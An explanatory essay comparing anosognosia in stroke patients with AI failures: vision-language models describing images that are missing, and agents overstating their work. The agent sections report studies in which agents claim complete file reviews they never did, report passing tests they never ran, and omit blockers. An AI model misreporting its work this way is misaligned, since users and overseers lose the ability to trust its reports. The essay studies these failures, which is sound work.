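If a model guesses from the wording of a question and only then invents an image to go with its guess, telling it that there is no image should not affect its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. In one condition, they sent the questions without the images and did not mention that the images were missing. In the other, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess and its reasons.

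Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On one that covers 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model reasons cautiously from the visible clues in the question when told to guess. When it proceeds as though an image exists, they think it also draws on hidden patterns in how people write such questions, which it would have learned from questions that came with images.

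This is plausible, but the added instruction changed three things at once. It announced that the image was missing, invited a guess, and asked for reasons. The word "guess" alone might lead a model to put in less effort. A third condition that announced the missing image but still asked for the correct answer would help separate these effects. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify the internal mechanism.

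The experiments give firmer evidence about why the models assume there is an image. Instructing them to rely on visual evidence raised the mirage rate, as did giving them a false count of attachments. Telling GPT-5.1 that the image was gone made it reason from the question instead. The image was absent in all of these conditions and only the text differed, so the models seem to infer that an image exists largely from the text. A question such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" implies that there is an X-ray, and most such questions in training do come with an image.

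### OpenAI's deleted-image test

OpenAI had been running a similar test since 2025. It took CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, deleted every chart and measured how often its models answered anyway. When it launched GPT-5 that August, OpenAI reported that its earlier model o3 had given confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave results for two newer models, with separate figures for prompts that demanded a strict answer format and prompts that did not.

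| Reasoning version of | All prompts | Strict format | Lenient format |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | – | 88.8% | 54% |

The low figure for GPT-5 followed training aimed at this problem. OpenAI gave the model tasks it could not complete, including questions about unavailable images, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. The training addressed an incentive to bluff, since a confident answer can earn a reward that an honest admission would not.

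The improvement did not last. OpenAI attributes part of the rise in GPT-5.2 to strict prompts, such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to say that the chart is missing, so the model prioritized the format. But GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 on the lenient prompts, and the format made no difference to GPT-5.1. Over the same period, OpenAI's estimate of deception in real conversations fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so a model can become more honest overall while getting worse at noticing a missing image.

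GPT-5 scored 9% on this test, yet it was among the models that averaged more than 60% in the study by Asadi and colleagues. Several differences between the tests probably contributed. OpenAI measured GPT-5 with its reasoning set to high, while Asadi and colleagues also ran models with reasoning turned off or down. OpenAI's test closely resembled one of the situations it had trained GPT-5 to handle. OpenAI counted answers that its grader classed as deceptive, while Asadi and colleagues counted every answer without an admission or a hedge. A mirage rate therefore depends on the prompt and scoring rule as well as the model, so rates from different tests are not comparable.

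### Training a model to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that ordinary training produces mirages because it barely penalises a model for ignoring images. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that reads only the question. The difference between their training losses is

loss without image − loss with image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

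A is the answer, Q the question and V the image. H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the wording of a yes-or-no question lets a model guess the answer correctly 95% of the time. The image can then add at most 0.29 bits, compared with one bit if the wording gave no clue. Training therefore only weakly favors a model that uses the image over one that ignores it.

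Ordinary training also never includes questions whose image is missing or wrong, so it doesn't teach the model how to respond to them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had the most likely image for the question. People tend to photograph and publish noteworthy things, which would explain the invented melanomas.

Their remedy, published in October 2026, has two stages. The first trains the part of the model that passes visual information to the language model, so that a question matches its own image better than four others. The second shows the model each question four times: with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. Training rewards the model for declining to answer in the last three cases.

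They applied the method to ten openly available models, some of them several times, for a total of 15 training runs. On new questions with black or wrong images, the models produced mirages in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases before training and 2.9% to 18.1% after. These rates are probably overestimates, because human raters judged many of the flagged answers acceptable.

However, trained models also decline some questions they could have answered. Over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of valid images it wrongly declined rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8%, and ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across runs. The runs with the fewest mirages declined the most valid images. In the worst case, a run of another model cut mirages to 2.9% but wrongly declined 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

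Most of the remaining mirages involved wrong images of the right kind, such as one chest X-ray substituted for another. Averaged over its four runs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on black images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on these substituted images. A black image is obviously unusable, but a model has to read the wrong X-ray closely to discover that it does not show what the question asks about.

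To find out which part of the training mattered, Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures of examples:

| Training examples | Mirages on black or wrong images |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% |
| Valid images only | 96.4% |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% |
| Valid and black images | 61.1% |
| Valid, black and both kinds of wrong image | 6.1% |

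More training on valid images made the problem much worse, and general training in refusing did not fix it. Training on black images alone eliminated mirages on black images but left the mirage rate above 90% on wrong images. The model learned to recognise the particular kinds of bad input it was trained on. Ahmed and colleagues always supplied an image, even if it was only black, so their results do not show how the trained models would respond to a question with no attachment.

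Developers can also leave the model unchanged and screen its answers. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 models. The researchers lowered the rate to 7.5% by using a separate image-matching model to check whether each image fitted its question and withholding the answer if it did not.

Evidence on the newest commercial models is less specific. The baseline safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimate deception on a representative sample of user conversations and do not include the deleted-image test. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to "hallucinate inputs". *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of an earlier Mythos model, explains that the company uses this term for invented tools as well as invented content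 from missing files. Anthropic's finding suggests progress on this wider problem, but it does not include a mirage rate to compare with those for GPT-5 or o3.

### How close the match is

The patient who claimed to see a white coat and the model that claimed to read a licence plate both gave a specific answer that suited the situation but had no visual basis. Of the clinical explanations, disconnection comes closest to describing the model, because a working language system produces an answer without any visual input. The explanation that patients mistake imagery for sight resembles Ahmed and colleagues' suggestion that the model fills in a likely image, but they assumed this in their theory and did not observe it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for signs of mirages in models' internal activations. Memory loss has no counterpart in the 200-question test, because the models had no earlier failure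 to forget when they answered each question.

The patient, however, has lost a sense, while the model's vision works as soon as somebody attaches the image. The model is more like a sighted person asked about a photograph they haven't been shown. Checking is also much easier with a model. The software around it can count the attachments before passing on a question, and one sentence saying that the image was gone changed how GPT-5.1 answered. When doctors told the 61-year-old man that he had misnamed the watch, he did not accept it. But counting attachments would not catch a wrong X-ray, an error that even the specially trained models often missed.

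Most people who go blind know it, as the 57-year-old man did after his first strokes, so doctors look for additional damage to explain a denial. A vision-language model, by contrast, can describe a missing image without any damage. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on valid images made it do so almost every time, and it learned to decline only when Ahmed and colleagues trained it to.

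## The paralysed arm that seems to move, and agents that report work they did not do

A stroke patient known as CR told her examiners that her paralysed left arm could move without any problem. When they asked her to move it, she tried, and after a few seconds she "appeared to be satisfied with her performance". *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* cites her as someone who feels in control of movements she cannot make. The monitoring account is meant to explain how trying to move can feel like moving.

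### How the brain checks a movement

When a healthy person decides to lift an arm, the brain sends a command to the muscles. According to a theory by Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and colleagues, summarised in *Modulation of Motor Awareness*, the brain also uses a copy of that command to predict how the movement will feel. A system called the comparator then checks the prediction against feedback from the limb. If the arm has not moved, the mismatch signals that the movement failed.

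On this theory, the feeling of moving comes mainly from the prediction. Benjamin Libet found that people become aware of moving a hand slightly before its muscles contract, so that awareness cannot come from feedback. Patrick Haggard and Elena Magno delayed people's hand movements with a magnetic pulse to the motor cortex, but people's estimates of when they had moved hardly changed.

Healthy people also miss small mismatches. In an experiment by Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod, described in *The psychology of volition*, participants had to move a hand slightly sideways to keep a cursor going straight. They corrected for the false feedback but did not notice that their hand was off course unless it deviated by more than about 15 degrees. An arm that does not move at all should produce a much larger mismatch, so the monitoring account has to explain why some patients don't notice it.

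### No intention, or no comparison

The neurologist Kenneth Heilman proposed that these patients never form an intention to move the arm. Without an intention there is no prediction of movement, so there is no mismatch to notice when the arm stays still. Heilman and colleagues tested this in 1994 by recording from the chest muscles, which normally tense on both sides when a person squeezes hard with one hand. When they asked a patient with anosognosia to squeeze with his paralysed hand, neither side tensed, but this was only one patient. The proposal also doesn't explain CR's satisfaction as well as it explains why someone might fail to discover a paralysis, since she seemed to believe that she had moved.

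Anna Berti and colleagues, whose interview asks patients to touch the examiner's hand, favour a different version. They think the patient forms the intention and the prediction normally, but damage to the comparator prevents the brain from detecting the mismatch. The prediction then goes uncorrected, so the patient feels a movement that never happened.

A drawing task provides some evidence that these patients do plan movements. When healthy people draw lines with one hand and circles with the other, each hand's movement distorts the other's, so the lines become slightly oval. Francesca Garbarini and colleagues asked patients to draw lines with the healthy right hand while trying to draw circles with the paralysed left one. The lines became oval in patients with anosognosia, but not in paralysed patients who knew that the left hand was not moving. *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective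 tool to investigate productive behaviors* takes such results to mean that the brain programs the paralysed hand much as it programs a working one.

Berti and colleagues looked for the comparator in 2005 by mapping brain damage in patients with right-hemisphere strokes. Those who denied their paralysis tended to have damage in areas that plan and control movement, especially the premotor cortex. Berti's group concluded that the network that produces movements may also monitor them. *What is Mine?* (Invernizzi, Gandola and colleagues, 2013) compared this map with brain scans of five patients who said their paralysed limb was not their own but knew it was paralysed. Most of the areas on the map were intact in these patients, as Berti's view would predict.

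Lesion maps cannot show that damage to one area causes anosognosia, because a stroke usually damages neighbouring areas too. *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* reports a more direct test in 12 patients who were awake during surgery for tumours in the left hemisphere. Each patient rotated a handle with the right hand while surgeons briefly stimulated different parts of the cortex. Stimulating either the premotor cortex or the area that receives touch signals stopped the hand, but only stimulation of the premotor cortex left patients unaware that it had stopped. This is the strongest evidence that the premotor cortex contributes to monitoring movement, although it comes from the left hemisphere and most recorded anosognosia follows damage to the right hemisphere.

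A comparator in the premotor cortex probably isn't the whole explanation. *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* describes a proposal that awareness of intended movements depends on a circuit across the frontal and parietal lobes that includes the premotor cortex. Valentina Pacella and colleagues, in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (2019), analysed 174 stroke patients and linked anosognosia to damage in three sets of connections: those for controlling movement, for emotion and memory, and for directing attention to unexpected events. Feedback from the limb may also be weak or missing, since loss of the sense of limb position was the best early predictor of anosognosia in Vocat and colleagues' study. Parr, Rees and Friston, in *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* (2018), describe anosognosia partly as giving too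 little weight to sensory signals. On that view, the brain might register the mismatch but treat it as noise.

### A false hand that stayed still

If the prediction takes the place of feedback, patients should be most likely to perceive a movement when they intended to make it. Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues tested this in 2008 with eight patients whose left side was paralysed, four with anosognosia and four without. They placed a lifelike rubber left hand in the patient's view. Before each trial they told the patient to raise the left hand, told the patient that an experimenter would raise it, or gave the patient no reason to expect movement. The rubber hand then moved or stayed still, and the patient reported whether it had moved.

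The patients with anosognosia were more likely to say that a motionless hand had moved when they had intended to move it than when they expected someone else to move it or expected no movement. The instructions had no such effect on the other four patients, who correctly reported that the hand was still. The difference between conditions favours Berti's version over Heilman's, because patients who formed no intention would have had no reason to answer differently when they were supposed to move the hand themselves. But four patients with anosognosia are too few to show how common this pattern is.

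A related idea is that patients confuse movements they imagine with movements they perform. Psychologists use the term reality monitoring for telling imagined events from real ones, and *The Role of Reality Monitoring in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues, 2010) examined its part in the condition. In experiments published in 2009, Jenkinson's group found that patients with anosognosia had trouble remembering which drawings they had seen and which they had only imagined. Since drawings involve no movement, this suggests a problem wider than a faulty comparator for the arm. Beccherle and colleagues note that researchers long paid less attention to imagery than to the dispute between the intention and comparison versions.

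The main objection to the monitoring account is that many patients notice when an attempt fails. In Berti's own interview, some deny the paralysis but admit that they did not reach the examiner's hand. Their comparison of intended with actual movement must have worked well enough to detect the failure, perhaps through vision, yet they still say that the arm is fine. At best, the monitoring account explains only patients like CR, who believe that a particular movement happened. For the others, something must prevent the failure from changing what they believe about the arm. *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* (Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem.

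### Agents that report reading files they never opened

The AI system most like CR is an agent that overclaims, which means it reports an action or level of completion that its own record contradicts. Some tests provoke such reports by obstructing the agent. In one scenario from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), a download tool did not work, and some agents made up the file's contents, saved them and reported success.

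*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when nothing is broken. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five file-review tasks, each requiring a one-page brief. Two use documents: planning a software team's next few weeks of work from 519 files, and checking 240 mathematical proofs. The other three use code and involve between 100 and 221 files each: a security audit, an infrastructure review and a decision on whether to release a payments service. Each of the eight commercial models could fit all of a task's files into its context at once.

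Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs. Smyth and colleagues used each run's transcript to determine which files the agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the agent, including through a search. If any file remained unopened, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the agent's report disclosed the gap, omitted it or falsely claimed complete coverage.

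Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report: in 52.8% the agent claimed a complete review, and in 27.5% it did not mention the unopened files. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models that left files unopened were no more likely to disclose it.

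In the worst example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. GPT-5.6-terra misled more subtly, writing that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, which was true, although it had not opened 85 of them. Only Sonnet's report resembles CR's claim to have moved, because GPT-5.6-terra said nothing false about what it had done. The 52.8% figure is therefore better than the 80.4% figure for a comparison with anosognosia.

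Smyth and colleagues also planted between one and four defects in each task, to see whether the unopened files mattered:

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

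Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. But agents that admitted a gap missed even more, so the false claim does not cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. The false claim is harmful later, because a user who believes it has no reason to check what the agent did not read.

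These rates should not be applied to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues built only five tasks, and made them large and tedious because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models. The classification of reports looks more secure. The judge classified each incomplete run eight times and gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of the runs, though consistency does not prove that the answers were right.

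Severe cases are much rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found serious misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. On difficult work, however, an agent's claim of success may be weak evidence that it succeeded. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test in which agents build on their own code, agents declared a step complete and named no shortcoming in 52% of the steps they failed and 73% of those they passed. In another 26% of failed steps, they named specific problems but stopped anyway, typically with more than an hour left. Those agents resemble patients with anosodiaphoria more than patients with anosognosia.

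### When the agent delegates the reading

Some agents can delegate parts of a job to subagents, which are further copies of a model that do the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of delegating in another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half of the runs and prohibiting them in the rest.

Delegation made the reviews more thorough. The average share of files opened rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of them with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

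Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. Users were still better off overall, because incomplete reviews became so much rarer. Going by the figures, misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%. The remaining incomplete reviews may also have been the harder cases, so the two percentages may not be comparable.

An agent can also give a false report because it delegated the work. If a subagent skips a file and sends back a confident summary, the main agent may pass on the error without having seen any evidence that the summary is wrong. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic acknowledging that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. This is more like a manager trusting a careless employee than a patient misjudging her own arm.

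### Whether agents know that a claim is false

CR apparently believed what she said. A transcript can show that an agent's claim is false, but not whether the agent would recognise it as false. Smyth and colleagues chose not to question the agents afterwards, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of agents that persuade and deceive one another, asks an agent after an interaction whether it believed everything it said, said things it believed false at the time, or is unsure. It treats the acknowledged falsehoods as a lower bound on deliberate deception, since an agent that lied may deny it, and the remaining falsehoods as an upper bound on honest error.

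Even the lower bound depends on the agent remembering its earlier state correctly. An agent that rereads its transcript might notice the error for the first time and then say it had known all along. Similarly, some patients admit a weakness during a demonstration and deny it again minutes later. A later answer is therefore weak evidence of what the speaker knew when making the claim.

The direction of the errors is more informative. *AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then checked their final reports against the record. In all nine reports that the record contradicted, the agent had claimed to have finished. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted. If the errors were random, agents would sometimes understate their work. Vocat and colleagues found a similar bias in patients, who overestimated what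 they could do with the paralysed hand but not with the healthy one. In agents, one possible cause is training that rewards the appearance of success.

### Reports that drift back to the plan

On the monitoring account, a patient's report follows the intended movement when the actual one fails. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, looked for something similar in 5,851 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. Many agents state a plan before they start and summarise their work at the end, while the surrounding software logs each action. The researchers reduced all three to sequences of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated a "repair index":

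repair = (LCS(R, P) − LCS(R, L)) / |R|

R is the final report, P the plan and L the log. LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. If it reports all three steps, the report shares three with the plan and two with the log, and the index is (3 − 2) / 3, or about 0.33. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

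Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could calculate the index for 2,327 sessions. Its median was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55, and when they departed furthest, their reports did tend to resemble the abandoned plan more.

Part of this correlation comes from how the measures are defined. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, any series of steps shared by the report and the plan also appears in the log, so the index cannot be positive. The more planned steps the agent skips, the higher the index can go. So we would expect some correlation even if agents had no tendency to repeat their plans. Comparing the result with one from reports shuffled between sessions would show how much drift remains after accounting for this effect.

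Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims in the reports were false, but their measure failed validation. For 99 claims, they compared a language model's verdicts with their own reading of the logs. The model marked 67% of the claims as supported, while the human reader marked only 36%, and agreement between them was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported. The human reader's 36% is not an overall rate either, because they 
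selected the 99 claims to cover different verdicts.

The individual cases are clearer. One agent reported "All tests pass" after only searching the text of the test files, without running them. Another reported creating a pull request, a proposal to merge code changes, although the log contained no such action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that such agents may have believed they had reached the state they described. They could not test this, but it matches the monitoring account of CR.

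### Whether a model has anything like a comparator

A comparator needs a prediction, feedback and a process that compares them. Researchers have found internal signals in language models that do part of this.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer a question about a person. By default, a group of internal features pushes the model towards saying that it does not know. When the name is familiar, other features suppress that response. The researchers activated these familiarity features during a question about Michael Batkin, a name the model did not know, and it answered that he played chess.

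The signal can also misfire without interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model recognised his name and named a well-known paper that he did not write. The signal operates before the model answers and indicates whether the model probably has enough information to do so. It is closer to a feeling of knowing than to the comparator for movement, because it does not compare an intended answer with the actual one.

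Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, came closer to finding a comparator in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activity that represents a concept in a model, then added that pattern while the model was doing something else and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported an injection when there was none.

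In another experiment, Lindsey put an unrelated word such as "bread" into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into the activity that preceded the answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for choosing it. The model therefore seems to check what it said against a trace of what it was about to say. This is the closest of these findings to the comparison of intention with outcome. Like Fotopoulou's false-hand experiment, it changes the report by changing the apparent intention. But it involves only a single word, and an agent's report may cover hundreds of actions.

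Over a long task, the agent's feedback is its transcript, which is usually in its context. The transcript does not list the files that the agent failed to open, so to find any gap, the agent has to compare the files it was asked to read with those it read. Smyth and colleagues' software made this comparison automatically. Each of the 12 models disclosed the gap in at least some incomplete runs, so none lacked the ability altogether.

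Agents often skip such checks even when they are easy. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) counted 137 false claims that trading agents made about past payments, which they had a tool to check. The agents made another 70 false claims about past deliveries, which no tool could confirm. Just before about half of those 70, the agent had looked at its current stock, which could not show whether the delivery had happened. In *Multi-step SWE*, an agent running Claude Fable 5.1 judged 11 pieces of its code acceptable after its own checking program had flagged them.

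An agent can also read feedback and still report what it expected. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to approve the proof. In the runs where it approved, it restated that step correctly without mentioning the change, and said that every step was justified, although the proof gave no justification for the faulty one. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and did not check the one it was given, but they have not established the mechanism. The error resembles that of the patients who saw a motionless hand and reported the movement they had planned.

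Newer models still have this problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, so the models must have had the information they left out, at least in the cases that the instructions fixed. An instruction could not correct the reports of a patient whose comparator no longer detects that the arm is still.

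## Failures that do not change expectations, in patients and in models

A woman with a paralysed left side warned her doctor to step aside in case her left leg kicked out when it moved. After the doctor confronted her with the paralysis several times, she said, "Since you say you think I'm paralyzed I believe I am." When asked very soon afterwards whether she really believed this, she said "No". Langer and Bogousslavsky retell her case to show how briefly such an admission can last. The belief-updating account fits patients like her, who admit a problem but do not revise what they believe they can do.

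### Gloves, cutlery and a shirt

Kirsch and colleagues tested this account by asking patients to predict their performance before and after they failed at a task. They recruited 26 people from seven London stroke wards, all with left-sided paralysis from a first right-hemisphere stroke less than four months earlier. They used standard interviews to class 11 as unaware of the paralysis and 15 as aware. The tasks, which none of the patients could do, were putting on gloves, cutting food with a knife and fork, and buttoning a shirt with both hands.

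The experimenter put the gloves, cutlery or shirt on a table, 30 cm to the left or right of the patient's midline, and asked how well the patient could do the task "in your current state", from 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely well). The patient had up to a minute to try, rated the attempt on the same scale, and then predicted again how well they could do it. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 5. They repeated the procedure after at least 20 minutes, with a different object on the other side. Since patients with right-hemisphere strokes often neglect the left, Kirsch and colleagues expected failures on that side to have less effect.

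The unaware patients' first forecasts were much higher than the aware patients', whichever side the object was on. After trying, most of the unaware patients rated the attempt well below their forecast, again with no significant difference between the sides. But the side did affect the second forecast. When the object was on the right, most patients stayed close to their low rating of the attempt, and only three raised their estimate. When it was on the left, most raised their estimate again, and only three left it where it was. One patient, who admitted failing with the gloves, explained, "If we were at home, this would be no problem."

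### How much one failure should count

To work out how far a forecast ought to move, Kirsch and colleagues used a rule from Bayesian statistics, which weighs an existing belief and new evidence by how reliable each is:

new estimate = prior + [evidence confidence / (evidence confidence + prior confidence)] × (observed − prior)

The prior is the first forecast, and "observed" is the patient's own rating of the attempt. If a patient forecasts 8, rates the attempt 1, and is equally confident in both, the fraction is one half and the new estimate is 8 + ½ × (1 − 8) = 4.5. If her confidence is 4 in the forecast and 1 in the rating, the fraction falls to one fifth and the new estimate is 6.6. If she had no confidence in the rating, her estimate would stay at 8.

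A patient can see a failure, rate it accurately and still reasonably expect to do well next time if she gives the observation little weight. There are signs that the unaware patients gave it little weight, since they appeared less confident than the aware patients in their ratings of the attempt.

Giving failures little weight slows learning but doesn't prevent it. Under the same rule, confidence in the new estimate is the sum of the two earlier confidences. If the patient with confidence 4 in her forecast of 8 rates every further attempt 1, again with confidence 1, her estimate falls to 3.0 after ten failures. This fits the many patients who recover awareness within weeks. A patient who still denies a paralysis after months of daily failures must be giving those failures almost no weight, forgetting them, or treating each one as an exception.

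### Neglect as a measure of weak evidence

People may not be able to report how much weight their brains give to evidence. Kirsch and colleagues therefore tried a second version of the rule, which replaces the confidence ratings with a score for neglect:

new estimate = prior + [1 / (1 + ν)] × (observed − prior)

Here ν combines the patient's results on two paper tests of neglect, crossing out lines and marking the middle of a line. The more neglect she has, the less she changes her expectation after seeing a result. With no neglect, the fraction is 1 and she adopts the observed result as her new expectation, however sure she was beforehand.

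How much less a patient learns depends on the scale of ν, which the published description leaves ambiguous. In it, both test scores run from 0 to 100 before averaging, but the combined score is also called "rescaled". If the patient who forecast 8 and observed 1 has half the maximum neglect, a ν that runs from 0 to 100 gives her a new estimate of 7.9, which means she has learned almost nothing, while a ν that runs from 0 to 1 gives 3.3.

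On the left, the neglect version predicted the unaware patients' second forecasts better than the confidence version (p = 0.008). On the right, neither version's predictions differed significantly from what patients said. Kirsch and colleagues conclude that neglect weakens the effect of failures on the left. But if ν does run to 100, the neglect version predicts that almost anyone with measurable neglect will return to their first forecast. It would then fit the results on the left equally well if patients had ignored the failure for some other reason. Each patient also has only one neglect score, so the formula gives failures on both sides the same weight and cannot by itself explain why the two sides differed.

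The comparison between sides also rests on only ten patients, who each made one attempt per side, with a different object each time (p = 0.040). The aware patients could not serve as a proper comparison group because their first forecasts were already so low that they had little to revise, so neglect might have the same effect on people without anosognosia. Neglect also does not explain the condition as a whole, since the unaware patients' first forecasts were just as unrealistic on the right.

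### Two deficits, or one broken connection

Many patients lose feeling in a limb or neglect one side without denying that they are paralysed. In *Anosognosia and the two-factor theory of delusions* (2005), Davies, Davies and Coltheart proposed that denial takes two deficits, one that hides the paralysis from the patient and another that stops her from rejecting the false belief that the limb works. A patient with only the first might not feel that her arm was still, but she would work it out after dropping a few cups. If she had only the second, she would have trouble giving up false beliefs in general but no reason to form this one.

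Langer and Bogousslavsky describe the second deficit as an impaired ability to reject inconsistent or implausible hypotheses. One explanation they discuss comes from the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran, who suggested that the left hemisphere keeps beliefs stable by making new facts fit them, while the right hemisphere detects large anomalies and forces a change of view. Right-hemisphere damage would then leave the left hemisphere free to explain away each failure.

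A 2013 study by Roland Vocat and colleagues offers some evidence for a general difficulty of this kind. They gave patients a series of clues to a target word, and the unaware patients kept their wrong guesses even when new clues contradicted them. The puzzle required no movement, so a failure to monitor the arm cannot explain the result. Vocat's group concluded that trouble adjusting beliefs contributes to anosognosia when combined with a loss of movement, limb sense or attention. This conclusion is close to the two-factor theory.

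Kirsch and colleagues object that earlier theories of this type simply add up separate deficits. In their Bayesian disconnection account, the stroke breaks connections between systems that register a movement, systems that judge how much it matters, and systems that maintain beliefs about the self. Neglect can then contribute to anosognosia without being sufficient for it, because it reduces the weight of evidence that other systems need.

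The lesion evidence fits this account fairly well. Pacella and colleagues linked anosognosia in 174 stroke patients to three sets of connections, one of which directs attention to unexpected events. In the gloves study, high second forecasts on the left were associated with damage to the insula and to fibres in the same attention network. Kirsch and colleagues call that analysis exploratory, and they used a lenient statistical threshold because they had so few patients. Two-factor theorists would also expect damage in more than one place, so we can't use either set of scans to choose between the theories.

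The Bayesian account may also explain too much. Parr and colleagues cite a theorem that any behaviour is optimal under some set of prior beliefs. They consider this a strength, because it lets researchers describe every disorder in the same terms. But it also means that researchers can always give a Bayesian description of a patient who ignores failures, whatever the cause. To test the account, they have to measure the weight of the evidence separately from the forecasts it is supposed to explain. The neglect score was an attempt to do this, so the doubt about its scale matters.

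Whichever theory is right, the gloves study is good reason to separate belief updating from monitoring. If the patients' only problem had been a comparator that missed the failure, they would have rated their attempts highly. Most did not. The side of the table affected their second forecasts but had no noticeable effect on their ratings. The few who rated an attempt above their forecast may have been more like CR.

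### Telling a model that it failed

With a language model, researchers can control exactly what it learns about its failures. Barkan, Black and Sourbut first studied forecasts alone in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026). They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks, and warned that wrongly predicting success would have serious consequences. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave higher forecasts, on average, for tasks they could solve than for those they could not. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing the two, except within the Claude family.

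In the second experiment, the model played a contractor who received nine offers in a row, each to solve one programming task for $1, with a $1 penalty for failure. For each offer, it gave a forecast and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it had to write the code and then learned whether the code worked. All of this stayed in its context, along with instructions to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence. Every model in the study could solve half the tasks, and none could solve the other half. Accepting every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect self-assessment would average 50 cents per offer.

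GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its decisions over the nine offers, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half, the ideal rate, and its profits rose because it took on fewer doubtful contracts. It had some ability to recognise which tasks it could do from the start, and this ability did not improve. Its stated forecasts fell much less than its acceptance rate. Every model in the experiment still expected to succeed more than half the time, even after failing about half the contracts it had accepted.

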